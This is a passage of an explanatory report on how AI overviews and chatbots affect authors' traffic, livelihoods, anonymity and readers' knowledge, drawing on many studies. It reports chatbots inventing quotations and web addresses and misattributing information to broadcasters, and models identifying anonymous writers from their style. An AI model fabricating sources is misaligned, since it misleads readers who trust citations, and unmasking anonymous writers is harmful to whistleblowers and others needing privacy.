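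One reason for caution about the Reddit result is that comments don't measure visits, and a community could have more comments but fewer silent readers. Zhang and colleagues also found no clear effect on the number of new posts. Explicit communities may have followed a different course for reasons unrelated to Google. And after Google launched AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions, the advantage of experience-based communities disappeared for comments and shrank by 59 per cent for commenters. An author who hopes people will visit her page for the detail competes with a service that can supply more detail on request.

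### Google's defence

Google maintains that AI overviews help websites. Zyppy's *How AI Overviews Shift Traffic From Publishers to Google* quotes Google's Liz Reid promising in May 2024 to focus on "sending valuable traffic to publishers and creators". Google argues that overviews make searching easier, so people search more, and that the links in them lead people to helpful pages. It also says that the remaining clicks are of higher quality.

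The experiment gives little support to any of this. People who saw overviews made about 98 searches in two weeks, and those who didn't made about five fewer, a difference well within the range of chance. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase, but an increase would also show up in each person's total clicks, which were lower among people who saw overviews. On the kind of search for which Google offers an overview, they made about 16 clicks over the two weeks, compared with between 23 and 24 for people who didn't see overviews.

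As for quality, Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long people stayed on a site or how often they left immediately. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* also reports that people returned to the search page about equally often. Links inside overviews produced only about 8 per cent of all clicks, too few to make up for the clicks overviews took from ordinary results.

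The discovery argument is stronger for Reddit, at least for the period before AI Mode. Google disputes the measure of referrals behind the Wikipedia result, according to Southern (2026) in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*. Setting the Wikipedia study aside would still leave the two randomised experiments.

Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence*, writes that Agarwal and Sen's paper "dismantles the main defense Google has offered", because it found lost traffic and no benefit to users. She has a strong case on traffic, but the evidence on benefits to users is thinner. People who rate two weeks of searching on a five-point scale may not register a few seconds saved on each search. They also often stop at the overview, which suggests that many find it good enough. Still, the ratings make a large improvement unlikely.

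Google could argue more convincingly that if it had never introduced overviews, some of its users might have moved to ChatGPT, which sends people to websites less often. Neither experiment can test this. Agarwal and Sen's participants lost their overviews for only two weeks, mostly without noticing, so they had no reason to go elsewhere.

### What does a typical site lose?

The number of readers an author loses depends on the loss from each search that shows an AI overview and on how many searches show one. Liu cites Similarweb's estimate that 43 per cent of American Google searches showed one by mid-2026, up from 15 per cent a year earlier.

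Suppose a site would get 1,000 visits a month from Google if there were no overviews. If 43 per cent of those visits come from searches that now show one, overviews affect 430 of them. Cutting the 430 by 40 per cent removes 172 visits, so the site keeps 828 and loses about 17 per cent:

0.43 × 0.40 = 0.172

If Google had shown overviews on 15 per cent of searches, the loss would have been 6 per cent. Most of the damage may therefore be recent, and it will grow if Google shows overviews more often.

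The calculation assumes that searches leading to the site show overviews as often as searches do nationally, that the site loses the average 40 per cent of its visits from searches with overviews, and that people search as often as they would without overviews. It also leaves out visits lost to chatbots and AI Mode.

Agarwal and Sen's data provide a check on the average. Across all searches, people made 0.52 clicks per search with overviews and 0.64 without, a loss of 19 per cent. Part of that gap is probably chance, because the groups also differed slightly on searches that had no overview to hide. Counting each person's total clicks over the two weeks gives a loss of about 15 per cent, so 17 per cent is a reasonable estimate for early 2026.

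This estimate is much less reliable for a single site. If 80 per cent of a piano tuner's search visitors arrive by asking why a key sticks, and Google's overviews cut visits from those searches by 40 per cent, she loses 32 per cent of her search visits. Her booking page might lose almost nothing, because people who want a piano tuned still need to hire someone. A site that gets half its visitors from newsletters or links on other sites loses half as large a share of its total visits as of its search visits.

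The tuner whose readers fell from 100 a month to 40 would have had a bigger loss than overviews cause on average. Even if all her readers came from Google and all their searches showed an overview, the average cut of 40 per cent would leave her with 60.

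## What else do authors lose?

Authors can lose by publishing even if their visitor numbers don't fall. A model may generate work that competes with the piano tuner's own, crawlers may raise the cost of running her site, and a model trained on her posts may identify her as the author of writing she chose not to sign. These losses affect different people, and keeping her next post offline would prevent only some of them.

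### Can a model write like a particular author?

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared how well language models and trained writers imitate 50 award-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. The 28 writers came from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, and three of them wrote an excerpt of up to 450 words for each author. The writers and three models from 2024 (versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) worked from the same prompt, which contained 20 samples of the author's prose, a description of the style and an outline of the excerpt's content.

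The researchers also bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books and fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of ChatGPT's model on each author's books.

Readers then compared a writer's excerpt with a model's, without knowing which was which. They chose the one they thought was better written or, in a separate task, the one closer to the author's style. The 28 writers were the expert readers, though they never judged their own excerpts, and 516 college graduates were the general readers. The table shows how often each group chose the model's excerpt.

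| | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, closer in style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted model, better written | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned model, closer in style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned model, better written | 58% | 70% |

The paper's headline numbers are odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. When general readers choose the fine-tuned model's style 80 per cent of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 for the model and 1 to 4 for the writer, which gives an odds ratio of about 16. The percentages for prompted models are calculated from their odds ratios. The experts' 58 per cent is the weakest of the four results for fine-tuned models, with a confidence interval of about 52 to 63 per cent.

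The fine-tuned models' excerpts shared little wording with the originals, so the models weren't just reproducing existing text. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, cost a median of $81, while the writers would have charged about $25,000. The $81 excludes the human work of turning the raw text into a publishable book.

However, readers in the experiment compared a model's imitation of Atwood with another writer's imitation, not with Atwood's own work, so the result is better evidence about ghostwriters than about Atwood's sales. A 450-word excerpt also doesn't test whether a model can sustain a plot, though newer models can presumably do better than those of 2024. The experiment was blind, whereas people who buy novels usually know whose name is on the cover. The *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, in which 54 per cent of more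 than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages, was also blind.

### Do buyers switch?

Stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license for their websites, provide evidence from an actual market. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a large platform that began to accept AI-generated images in December 2022. Sellers had to label them, so buyers knew which images were AI-generated. The platform still banned generated images in some markets, such as those for pictures containing brand names, which gave the researchers a comparison group.

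*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gives newer estimates from the project. Sales of images made without AI fell by 28 per cent and the number of artists actively producing them fell by 29 per cent, while total sales rose by 82 per cent. So for every 100 images the platform would otherwise have sold, it sold roughly 182, of which 72 were made without AI and 110 were generated. About 28 of the generated images replaced other images, and the other 82 were extra sales. Buyers evidently found pictures they wanted, but many of the artists who had previously supplied the market lost income.

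Stock images are more like functional text, such as product descriptions or the tuner's instructions for a sticking key, than like novels. A journalist who needs a picture of a woman filling up her car seldom cares who took it, whereas many people read a novelist for her voice. The platform also sets one price for every image, so the study can't show what happens to fees when sellers are free to undercut each other.

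Even among pictures, the effect depends on the kind of work. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examines Pixiv, a platform for anime and manga art, after the launch of a prominent image generator. Illustrators who didn't adopt AI as a main tool posted significantly less, but comic artists were less affected, because a comic needs a consistent style from one picture to the next. This is only an analogy for writing, but a self-contained explainer might be easier to replace than a long series that builds on itself.

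Books provide more direct evidence about text, and so far they show less displacement. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* reports that new e-books on Amazon rose from about 120,000 a month in late 2022 to 300,000 in late 2025. The research behind those numbers, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), found that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI-generated text and that people read these books less than others. Authors who were active before language models have kept up their output of books written without AI.

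A novelist who writes as many books as before could still earn less by selling fewer copies of each. New authors may have the hardest time, because they have no established readers and have to get noticed among 300,000 other titles. Bloggers who never charged for their writing have no sales to lose, but they compete for attention with anyone who can now generate a passable blog.

### Would withholding a book help?

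Generated work can hurt an author because a model has trained on her writing, or because models in general have become good at writing. Only the first kind of harm depends on her publishing her work. The stock artists, for example, would have lost the same sales to equally good image generators trained entirely on other people's pictures.

Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment partly separates these causes. Fine-tuning on an author's books raised the share of experts who thought the model's excerpt better written from 27 to 58 per cent, so access to her work matters. But general readers preferred the model's prose 57 per cent of the time even before fine-tuning, when it was only prompted. The prompted models still had 20 samples of the author's writing and may have trained on her books as well, so the experiment can't show how well a model would do if it had never encountered her work. Her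 work probably makes no difference to a model's ordinary competence, since models lose so little general ability when developers leave out many sites at once.

An established author has little to gain by holding back her next book, because across the 30 authors, fine-tuned models did about equally well whether they had trained on a large body of work or a small one. Putting the book behind a paywall wouldn't stop a determined imitator either, since the researchers bought their copies. An unpublished author does have a choice, because no model can imitate thrillers she has never released. But if she releases them later, she will still have to compete with generated ones.

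### Who pays for the crawlers?

Each time a crawler fetches a page, the site's owner pays for a little computing and bandwidth (the data its servers send out). In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth used to download images and other media from its servers had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024. The Star's *How AI scraper bots are putting Wikipedia under strain* (2025) attributes the growth mainly to bots that collect material for AI.

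Crawlers also cost more per page than human readers do. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, reprinted the foundation's finding that bots accounted for about 35 per cent of page views but at least 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic. If both figures describe the same traffic, a bot's page view was about three and a half times as likely as a person's to cause an expensive request:

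(65 / 35) ÷ (35 / 65) ≈ 3.4

Wikimedia explains the difference in its slides. The foundation keeps copies of popular pages in caching centres around the world, and these centres answer most human requests. Crawlers visit any page they can find, including those that hardly anyone reads, so their requests more often go on to a main data centre. But the 65 per cent covers all bots, including those of ordinary search engines, so AI developers are responsible for only part of it.

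Smaller institutions have fewer engineers to deal with the problem. Arbuckle and Adema, who edit a free scholarly journal, write in *Valuing the Role of the Editor* that AI companies' bots have overwhelmed the servers of open-access journals and sometimes knocked publishing platforms offline. Authors Alliance's *Library and Archives 101* describes how librarians at the University of North Carolina first blocked individual crawlers, then limited how fast anyone could fetch pages, and eventually made visitors' browsers pass an automatic check. The crawlers adapted at each stage by disguising themselves or switching to new internet addresses. For a library like this, the main expense may be staff time.

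Wikimedia can recover some of its costs because companies such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft pay for an organised feed of its content. Few libraries could offer anything similar alone. Authors Alliance suggests that libraries might do it together, though Wikimedia took years to build its service.

Most individual authors will barely notice crawlers. If crawlers fetch the tuner's post 1,000 times a month and the page is 100 kilobytes, they download 100 megabytes, about as much as a few minutes of video. If she uses a blogging service, the service pays for that traffic. Crawlers mainly burden archives with huge numbers of rarely visited pages, and people who run a large site from their own small server.

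Withholding new work does almost nothing to reduce the load crawlers put on a repository, because they keep fetching the old pages. A repository with 100,000 papers that declined to add one more would reduce that load by about 0.001 per cent. Authors who depend on the repository can still suffer, because nobody can read their papers while it is offline.

### Recognising unsigned writing

Suppose the tuner also uses a made-up name on a trade forum to complain about a piano manufacturer that supplies half her customers. She might want to keep those complaints separate from her business. Models make this harder because they can match anonymous text to a person's signed writing by its style or details.

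*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify who wrote a single text without searching the web or seeing a list of candidates. The best performer, Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, correctly identified who wrote 55 per cent of about 15,000 confidential reviews that researchers had written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Nobody had made public who wrote which review, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. It had probably learned the reviewers' interests and habits from their other writing.

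Fable identifies people far more often when they have published a lot. It identified the username behind 31 per cent of recent Reddit comments overall, but 2 per cent when the user had not been active in that community during the previous year, and 69 per cent when the user had posted there more than 500 times. It named the author for 4 per cent of stories by people without a profile on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, and for half of those by writers with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings.

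The model's confidence gave some indication of whether its answer was right. On recent public texts, about a quarter of its answers had a confidence of at least 25 per cent, and 87 per cent of those were correct. For every 1,000 texts, that means roughly 218 answers at this confidence name the right person and 32 name the wrong one. Mistakes made with at least 80 per cent confidence were much rarer, at about 3 in every 1,000 answers. Still, an employer using a model like this to find a whistleblower could punish someone who hadn't written the text.

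A text's content can reveal its author as much as its style can. Fable named the reviewer for 80 per cent of public peer reviews that cited the reviewer's own work and 17 per cent of the rest. Disguising the style gives only partial protection. After Desai and colleagues had a model reword a set of private reviews, accuracy in two other authorship tests, by Claude Opus 5.5 and a Gemini model, fell from about 41 per cent to 15 per cent. But Opus could still identify who wrote about 27 of 34 reworded stories by writers very familiar to it, compared with 32 before the rewording.

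In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that a Claude model had already recognised her from 125 words of an unpublished column. It could not identify friends who had published little, though it sometimes named other members of their social circle. Progress since then has been uneven. *Claude doesn’t know who you are* reports that the next version refused such requests more often and failed to recognise a minor blogger whom its predecessor had identified. Some of this unevenness depends on the developer's choices. Fable declined to answer about a quarter of the Reddit questions when Desai and colleagues asked through Anthropic's coding tool, but only about 1 per cent through its direct interface for programmers.

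A model that can search the web can identify an anonymous writer without prior information about them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from summaries of the users' posts, then had an AI agent search using the details that remained. The agent identified 226 users correctly and named the wrong person for 25. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

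Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who advertise their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, so most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify. They also tried a more realistic case, using interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some personal details. Among 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent appeared to identify 9 correctly and 2 incorrectly. The researchers had to judge the matches themselves because they had no confirmed list of names.

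Exposure matters most to people who publish a lot under one name and also need to write anonymously, such as academics who review their colleagues, or activists with a public blog. Someone who signs everything has no anonymity to lose. Prolific writers gain little by stopping now, because models have already trained on their old posts, and deleting those posts doesn't change the models' weights. Someone who has published very little can still protect herself by continuing to publish little. The tuner's single post probably wouldn't reveal her style to a model, but mentioning her town and an unusual make of piano on the forum could allow a model with search to identify her.

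She could avoid the risk entirely by not posting the complaint, but then other tuners wouldn't learn about the manufacturer.

### Using an author's name

A model that has learned to recognise a writer may also be able to imitate her. Desai and colleagues gave Opus the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and asked for two comments in each user's style, then asked the same model who had written them. Opus attributed at least one imitation to the target for 45 per cent of the accounts that it knew well and could identify from real comments, and for none of the accounts that it neither knew nor could identify. This doesn't show that the imitations would fool a human reader, especially one who knows the person.

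A company can exploit a writer's reputation without imitating their writing convincingly. In August 2025, the writing tool Grammarly introduced "Expert Review", which offered paying users AI-generated advice on their drafts under real people's names. According to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*, the names ranged from Stephen King and Steven Pinker to fairly obscure academics, none of whom appears to have given permission. Grammarly withdrew the feature after a backlash.

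The journalist Julia Angwin sued Grammarly's parent company, Superhuman, in March 2026 on behalf of herself and hundreds of others. *Grammarly Lawsuit Alleges Software Uses Names of Journalists, Authors* summarises her complaint, which accuses the company of using people's names and publicly available work to "craft writing advice that these experts did not give". These are allegations, but nobody disputes that Grammarly's feature displayed the names. Users might have blamed the person named for any bad advice, and when the advice was good, Grammarly was selling something that an editor like Angwin could have charged for.

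This kind of harm falls on authors who are well known enough for their names to be useful. Most of them would have stayed off the list of supposed reviewers if they had never published, but they would also have had no writing careers. Withholding new work would not have kept them off it. The Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly* notes that the list included Carl Sagan, who died in 1996.

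## What do readers gain and lose?

A chatbot's answer may serve readers better than the page it draws on, even when the page's author loses a visit. Suppose a man in Lisbon who reads only Portuguese has a sticking piano key. He would probably never have found a piano tuner's English post on how to fix it. A chatbot can find the post, translate the instructions, explain what a bushing is and leave out unrelated jokes. It can also get the repair wrong, and he would struggle to notice.

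### Faster answers from more places

The clearest measured gain is speed. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes two randomised experiments in which people who searched with a language model finished their tasks in about half the time, with fewer queries. They were about as accurate as people using ordinary search when the model was right, but tended to accept its mistakes. Saving time may not make people noticeably more satisfied, since hiding Google's AI overviews for two weeks left satisfaction ratings unchanged.

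Chatbots have also become good at finding recent facts. Over two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on that day's BBC reporting in six languages. The four best chatbots answered more than 90 per cent correctly, while earlier systems scored roughly 70 to 80 per cent on similar tests. When the chatbots had to answer without options, accuracy fell by 11 to 13 per cent for the best systems and by more for the others. BBC articles are also easy for search engines to find, so questions about a small local paper's stories would probably be harder.

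In July 2026 NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. Some questions were worded as if the false story were true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots corrected the falsehood about three-quarters of the time and left it entirely unchallenged less often than the search engines did. NPR judged the search engines leniently, passing them if the first page had one sound link, whether or not a searcher would have clicked it.

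The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links below them. Google's overviews rejected most of the falsehoods, but Bing's usually didn't. The 30 questions were based on only 15 false stories, so the ranking of particular products could easily change.

Answers can also draw on pages that a reader would have missed. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that a chatbot had found and summarised the only rebuttal to a conspiracy theory, a page written in Turkish. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that about 30 per cent of the websites cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results, and that these sites were slightly more credible than the other cited sites.

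The benefit is uneven across languages. The chatbots Suzgun and colleagues tested averaged 79 per cent on Hindi questions and 89 to 91 per cent on the others. They wrote Hindi fluently, but they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and English sources often gave different details from the Hindi report. Chatbots can also repeat the faults of the press in a reader's own language. NPR describes research in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English.

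### Do overviews match the pages they cite?

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending American searches on Google over 40 days in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the text of the cited pages. Two people checked 100 of the model's assessments and agreed with 98.

The cited pages supported 89 per cent of the claims. No cited page mentioned another 7.0 per cent, a cited page contradicted 2.7 per cent, and the cited pages disagreed with each other about the remaining 1.4 per cent. One overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, although according to its source the spacecraft would only loop around it. Overviews contained about 13 claims on average, of which between one and two were unsupported. But 42 per cent of overviews had no unsupported claims, and in about 3 per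 cent the sources supported fewer than half.

The true rate of unsupported claims is probably below 11 per cent. The researchers did not collect videos or social media posts, which overviews often cite. If those sources supported every missing or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, 5.3 per cent of all claims would still lack support. Weather forecasts also inflated the figure, because the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them. The overall average is a poor guide to any particular subject, because about half of the searches concerned sport. On health, the sources supported about 95 per cent of claims.

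Whether an overview's sources support a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. An overview may add a correct fact that none of its sources contains, which doesn't harm the reader but gives her no way to check it. It may also accurately summarize a page of bad advice, which is as useless to the man in Lisbon as an inaccurate summary of good advice.

### How reliable are answers about news?

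The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a larger test of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. For their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They then judged 2,709 answers in 14 languages.

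They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31 per cent) and included missing links and links to pages that did not support the claim. Next came inaccuracy (20 per cent), missing context (14 per cent) and opinion presented as fact (6 per cent). Some errors were basic, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all naming Francis as the current pope weeks after his death. Copilot's answer also gave the date he died.

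Gemini raised the 45 per cent figure considerably, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, compared with 30 to 37 per cent for the other three. Each question also began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have led Gemini to name a broadcaster whose reporting it had not used. The judges worked for organisations with a stake in the result, and the study did not test whether people would have done better with a search engine.

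The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between the two tests, the share of answers to the BBC's own questions with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 per cent, though significant accuracy problems fell only from 31 to 25 per cent. Developers have since replaced these models. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing its 2025 results in July 2026, so there is no direct measure of later progress.

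The best chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested got more than nine questions in ten right, but Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36 per cent of answers about elections contained a factual error. The kind of question probably explains much of the gap. Suzgun and colleagues asked for one detail from one article, such as a date or a place, while a question about an election can require many facts and some judgement about which ones matter.

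The EBU's results show the same pattern within one study. Leaving sourcing aside, journalists found significant problems in 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 48 per cent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) also concludes that chatbots can get the facts right and still fail on context and judgement.

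A chatbot's accuracy also depends on how a question is worded. When Suzgun and colleagues added a subtly false detail to their questions, models that had scored 88 to 96 per cent scored 19 to 70 per cent. Readers often misremember details, so they may ask such questions. Chatbots did better on NPR's propaganda questions, perhaps because those falsehoods had already spread widely enough for people to investigate them.

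### Wrong and missing credits

A credit lets a reader check an answer and see whose work it came from, but many chatbot answers allow neither. In the EBU study, 42 per cent of Gemini's answers contained no link to a specific page. In 54 per cent, Gemini attributed information to a source wrongly or in a way nobody could verify, which no other chatbot did in more than 4 per cent of its answers. In one answer to journalists at CBC, the Canadian broadcaster, Gemini cited "CBC News reports" on the causes of the Los Angeles fires, but none of its five links led to CBC.

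When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity produced two quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere and reworded a third. Several chatbots invented web addresses on broadcasters' sites. Norway's NRK worried that readers who followed a dead link on a divisive subject would think the broadcaster had quietly removed the article.

News publishers fared no better in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Columbia Journalism Review's 2025 comparison of eight AI search engines. According to Aral and colleagues, it found that the engines gave wrong citations 60 per cent of the time.

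False citations do damage because people rely on them without opening them. In a large experiment that Aral and colleagues describe, adding links to an answer made people trust it more, even when the links were wrong or invented, and the effect was stronger among people with less education. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click the links.

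Language models' errors harm writers as well as readers. In a BBC survey cited in the EBU report, 42 per cent of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. If a chatbot falsely told people that the tuner recommends oiling their bushings, they could damage their pianos and blame her.

### Do AI answers narrow what people read?

An ordinary search results page lists several authors' work separately, while an AI overview combines it into one text. To measure the difference, Aral and colleagues ran 11,372 searches in 2024 and 2025 with the location set to each of 243 countries, collecting 2.8 million sets of results.

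The researchers measured variety with software that turns text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared the average distance between pairs of snippets on a results page with the average distance between pairs of sentences or bullet points in an overview. Overviews were less varied on every kind of subject. The difference remained when the researchers had software rewrite both in a uniform style.

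A lower variety score on this measure doesn't necessarily mean fewer points of view. Suppose a search for sticking keys returns three snippets, one about damp pianos, one advertising a cleaning spray and one about a jammed laptop. If the distances between them are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the page scores 0.7. An overview with three sentences about damp, swollen felt and easing pliers might have distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and score 0.4. The results page scores higher partly because some of it is irrelevant. The measure doesn't distinguish irrelevant text from a disagreement between experts that a reader ought to know about.

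Aral and colleagues also found that overviews cited fewer highly credible websites than the ordinary results did, but their credibility ratings covered only about a fifth of the websites. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used scores that covered about 60 per cent of overview sources and half of the ordinary results. On their scale from 0 to 1, Reuters scores 1 and Facebook about 0.4. How the overview sources compared with the ordinary results depended on how far down the page a reader looks.

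| Ordinary results counted | Average credibility of ordinary results | Average credibility of overview sources |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| First three links | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| First ten links | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Whole first page | 0.62 | 0.73 |

Someone who reads only the top result therefore gets a slightly better source than an overview's average one, but the results further down are worse, largely because half of the links on the whole page led to social media and video sites. Different ratings don't fully explain the disagreement between the two studies, because Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery still found an advantage for overviews when they used a version of Aral and colleagues' ratings. The searches also differed. One team used old collections of questions and searched from all over the world. The other used trending topics in the United States some months later, by which time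 Google may have changed its choice of sources.

The studies also disagree about whether AI search favours large websites over small ones. Aral and colleagues found that overviews linked more to the 1,000 most visited sites. In Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's data, the five most cited sites supplied 20 per cent of overview citations but 47 per cent of ordinary links. The answer may depend on whether one counts YouTube and Facebook among the alternatives.

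Neither team observed readers, but *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment that did. It involved 37,561 readers of the *Washington Post* in October and November 2024. When they searched the newspaper's site, some saw only ordinary results, while others also saw an AI answer above the results, with links to up to five articles. Both groups searched the same archive.

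Readers who got AI answers encountered a wider range of topics. Lee and colleagues measure this range as an effective number of topics, which accounts for how evenly someone's reading is spread. Four topics read equally count as 4, but if one takes up 70 per cent of the reading and the other three take up 10 per cent each, they count as only about 2.6. The average rose from 4.58 to 5.55, and the share of reading on the ten most popular topics fell from 41 to 37 per cent. Readers also had more in common, because more of them encountered the most widely read topics.

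These results depend on counting each displayed answer as equal to an opened article, even if the reader scrolled straight past it. When Lee and colleagues counted only opened articles, they found no clear difference in how many topics each reader covered. However, the opened articles shifted towards less popular topics, and readers opened 6 per cent more articles in total, so the answers did not replace reading the newspaper's own articles.

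The two sets of findings can both be true. Aral and colleagues measured variety within the response to one search, whereas Lee and colleagues counted topics across everything a person read after a first search. Someone who asks about a war, a budget and a drought may learn about three subjects instead of one, but get a single account of each. Lee and colleagues did not measure viewpoints, so their results don't show whether those accounts were one-sided. Their readers also used only one newspaper's archive, and they warn that on Google or Perplexity, a wider range of topics could come with a narrower range of publishers.

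Aral and colleagues cite experiments in which people who searched by chatbot asked for and read a narrower set of views than people who used ordinary search. When the chatbot expressed an opinion, it tended to reinforce what the person already thought. This is more worrying for someone deciding how to vote than for someone repairing a piano. But *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) associates chatbot use with more individual exploration of the web, so chatbot use doesn't inevitably confine people to the chat window.

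### Learning from an answer

A reader can get the right answer from a language model and still learn less than she would from reading several web pages. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments in which 10,462 people learned about a topic from either a language model's summary or ordinary web links. Those who used the summaries gained shallower knowledge, even when both groups had seen the same core facts.

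Melumad and Yun attribute this to the work that a summary spares the reader. Someone with a page of links has to choose what to open, compare what she finds and fit it together, which builds her own understanding. If this is right, more accurate answers won't solve the problem, and may even give readers less reason to look further.

In one experiment, participants wrote advice based on what they had learned, and 1,501 other people judged it without knowing how the writers had done their research. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), the judges found the advice from people who had used a language model less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

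Judging people's advice is an imperfect test of their knowledge, since someone who understands a subject can still write a short, unoriginal note because they don't want to write more. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that participants were paid the same however good their advice was. Someone whose own piano was at stake might ask more follow-up questions.

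Studies of students often report more positive results. *The calculator analogy* describes four meta-analyses from 2025, which pool the results of many studies and generally associate language models with better achievement. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combines 12 trials of personalised learning aids with 955 participants. The aids raised scores by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 70th percentile. But results varied so much between trials that a new trial could plausibly find anything from substantial harm to a very large benefit, and the review rates the certainty of the evidence as very low.

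A learning aid that sets exercises and responds to mistakes makes a student do work that a summary would spare her. The trials also compared the aids with whatever the other students were using, rather than specifically with reading web pages. So the trials don't contradict Melumad and Yun, and they suggest that a tool's design matters more than whether it uses a language model. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes one experiment in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported being more engaged but did worse on a test than those who studied in the usual way.

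How much shallow learning matters depends on what the reader wants. The man in Lisbon wants to fix one stuck key, so he may reasonably prefer a quick answer. An apprentice tuner needs to be able to recognise the next fault, which a summary of this one won't cover.

### Would readers be better off if authors withheld good text?

Some harms require the author's work or name. A chatbot is unlikely to misquote the tuner if it has never encountered her. Withholding writing protects well-known publishers less, because a chatbot can attribute a claim to them without using anything they wrote, as Gemini did with CBC.

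Other harms come from merging many pages into one answer. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that how faithfully an overview reflected its sources had little to do with the quality of those sources. Removing good pages would therefore probably leave overviews about as faithful to their sources as before, but the sources would be worse. Readers also wouldn't learn more deeply from a summary of poor pages than from a summary of good ones.

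Factual errors would probably become more common if authors withdrew their work. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, finding the wrong page or no relevant page caused more than 70 per cent of mistakes, and a chatbot that found the right page nearly always gave the right answer. Switching off web search cut accuracy by 31 to 46 per cent, but that removes every page, good and bad. If only careful authors withdrew, chatbots would still find pages by careless and dishonest ones, which could be worse for readers than finding nothing. Reliable news sites already block AI crawlers more often than unreliable ones.

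Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more mistakes where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and other researchers also found that adding fact-checking articles to a model's training data can greatly improve its answers. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that chatbots rely heavily on fact-checking sites when they answer questions about disputed claims. But publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will use it. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) got false answers from several models both before and after it published articles on the claims.

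Readers might not notice that good sources had disappeared. The chatbots in the EBU study declined only 17 of 3,113 questions, so a gap in the available text is more likely to produce a weaker answer than a refusal. When Radio-Canada examined 108 sources ChatGPT had cited, 58 per cent were Wikipedia pages. The EBU suggests the reason is a lawsuit by Canadian news organisations against OpenAI, though it can't be sure.

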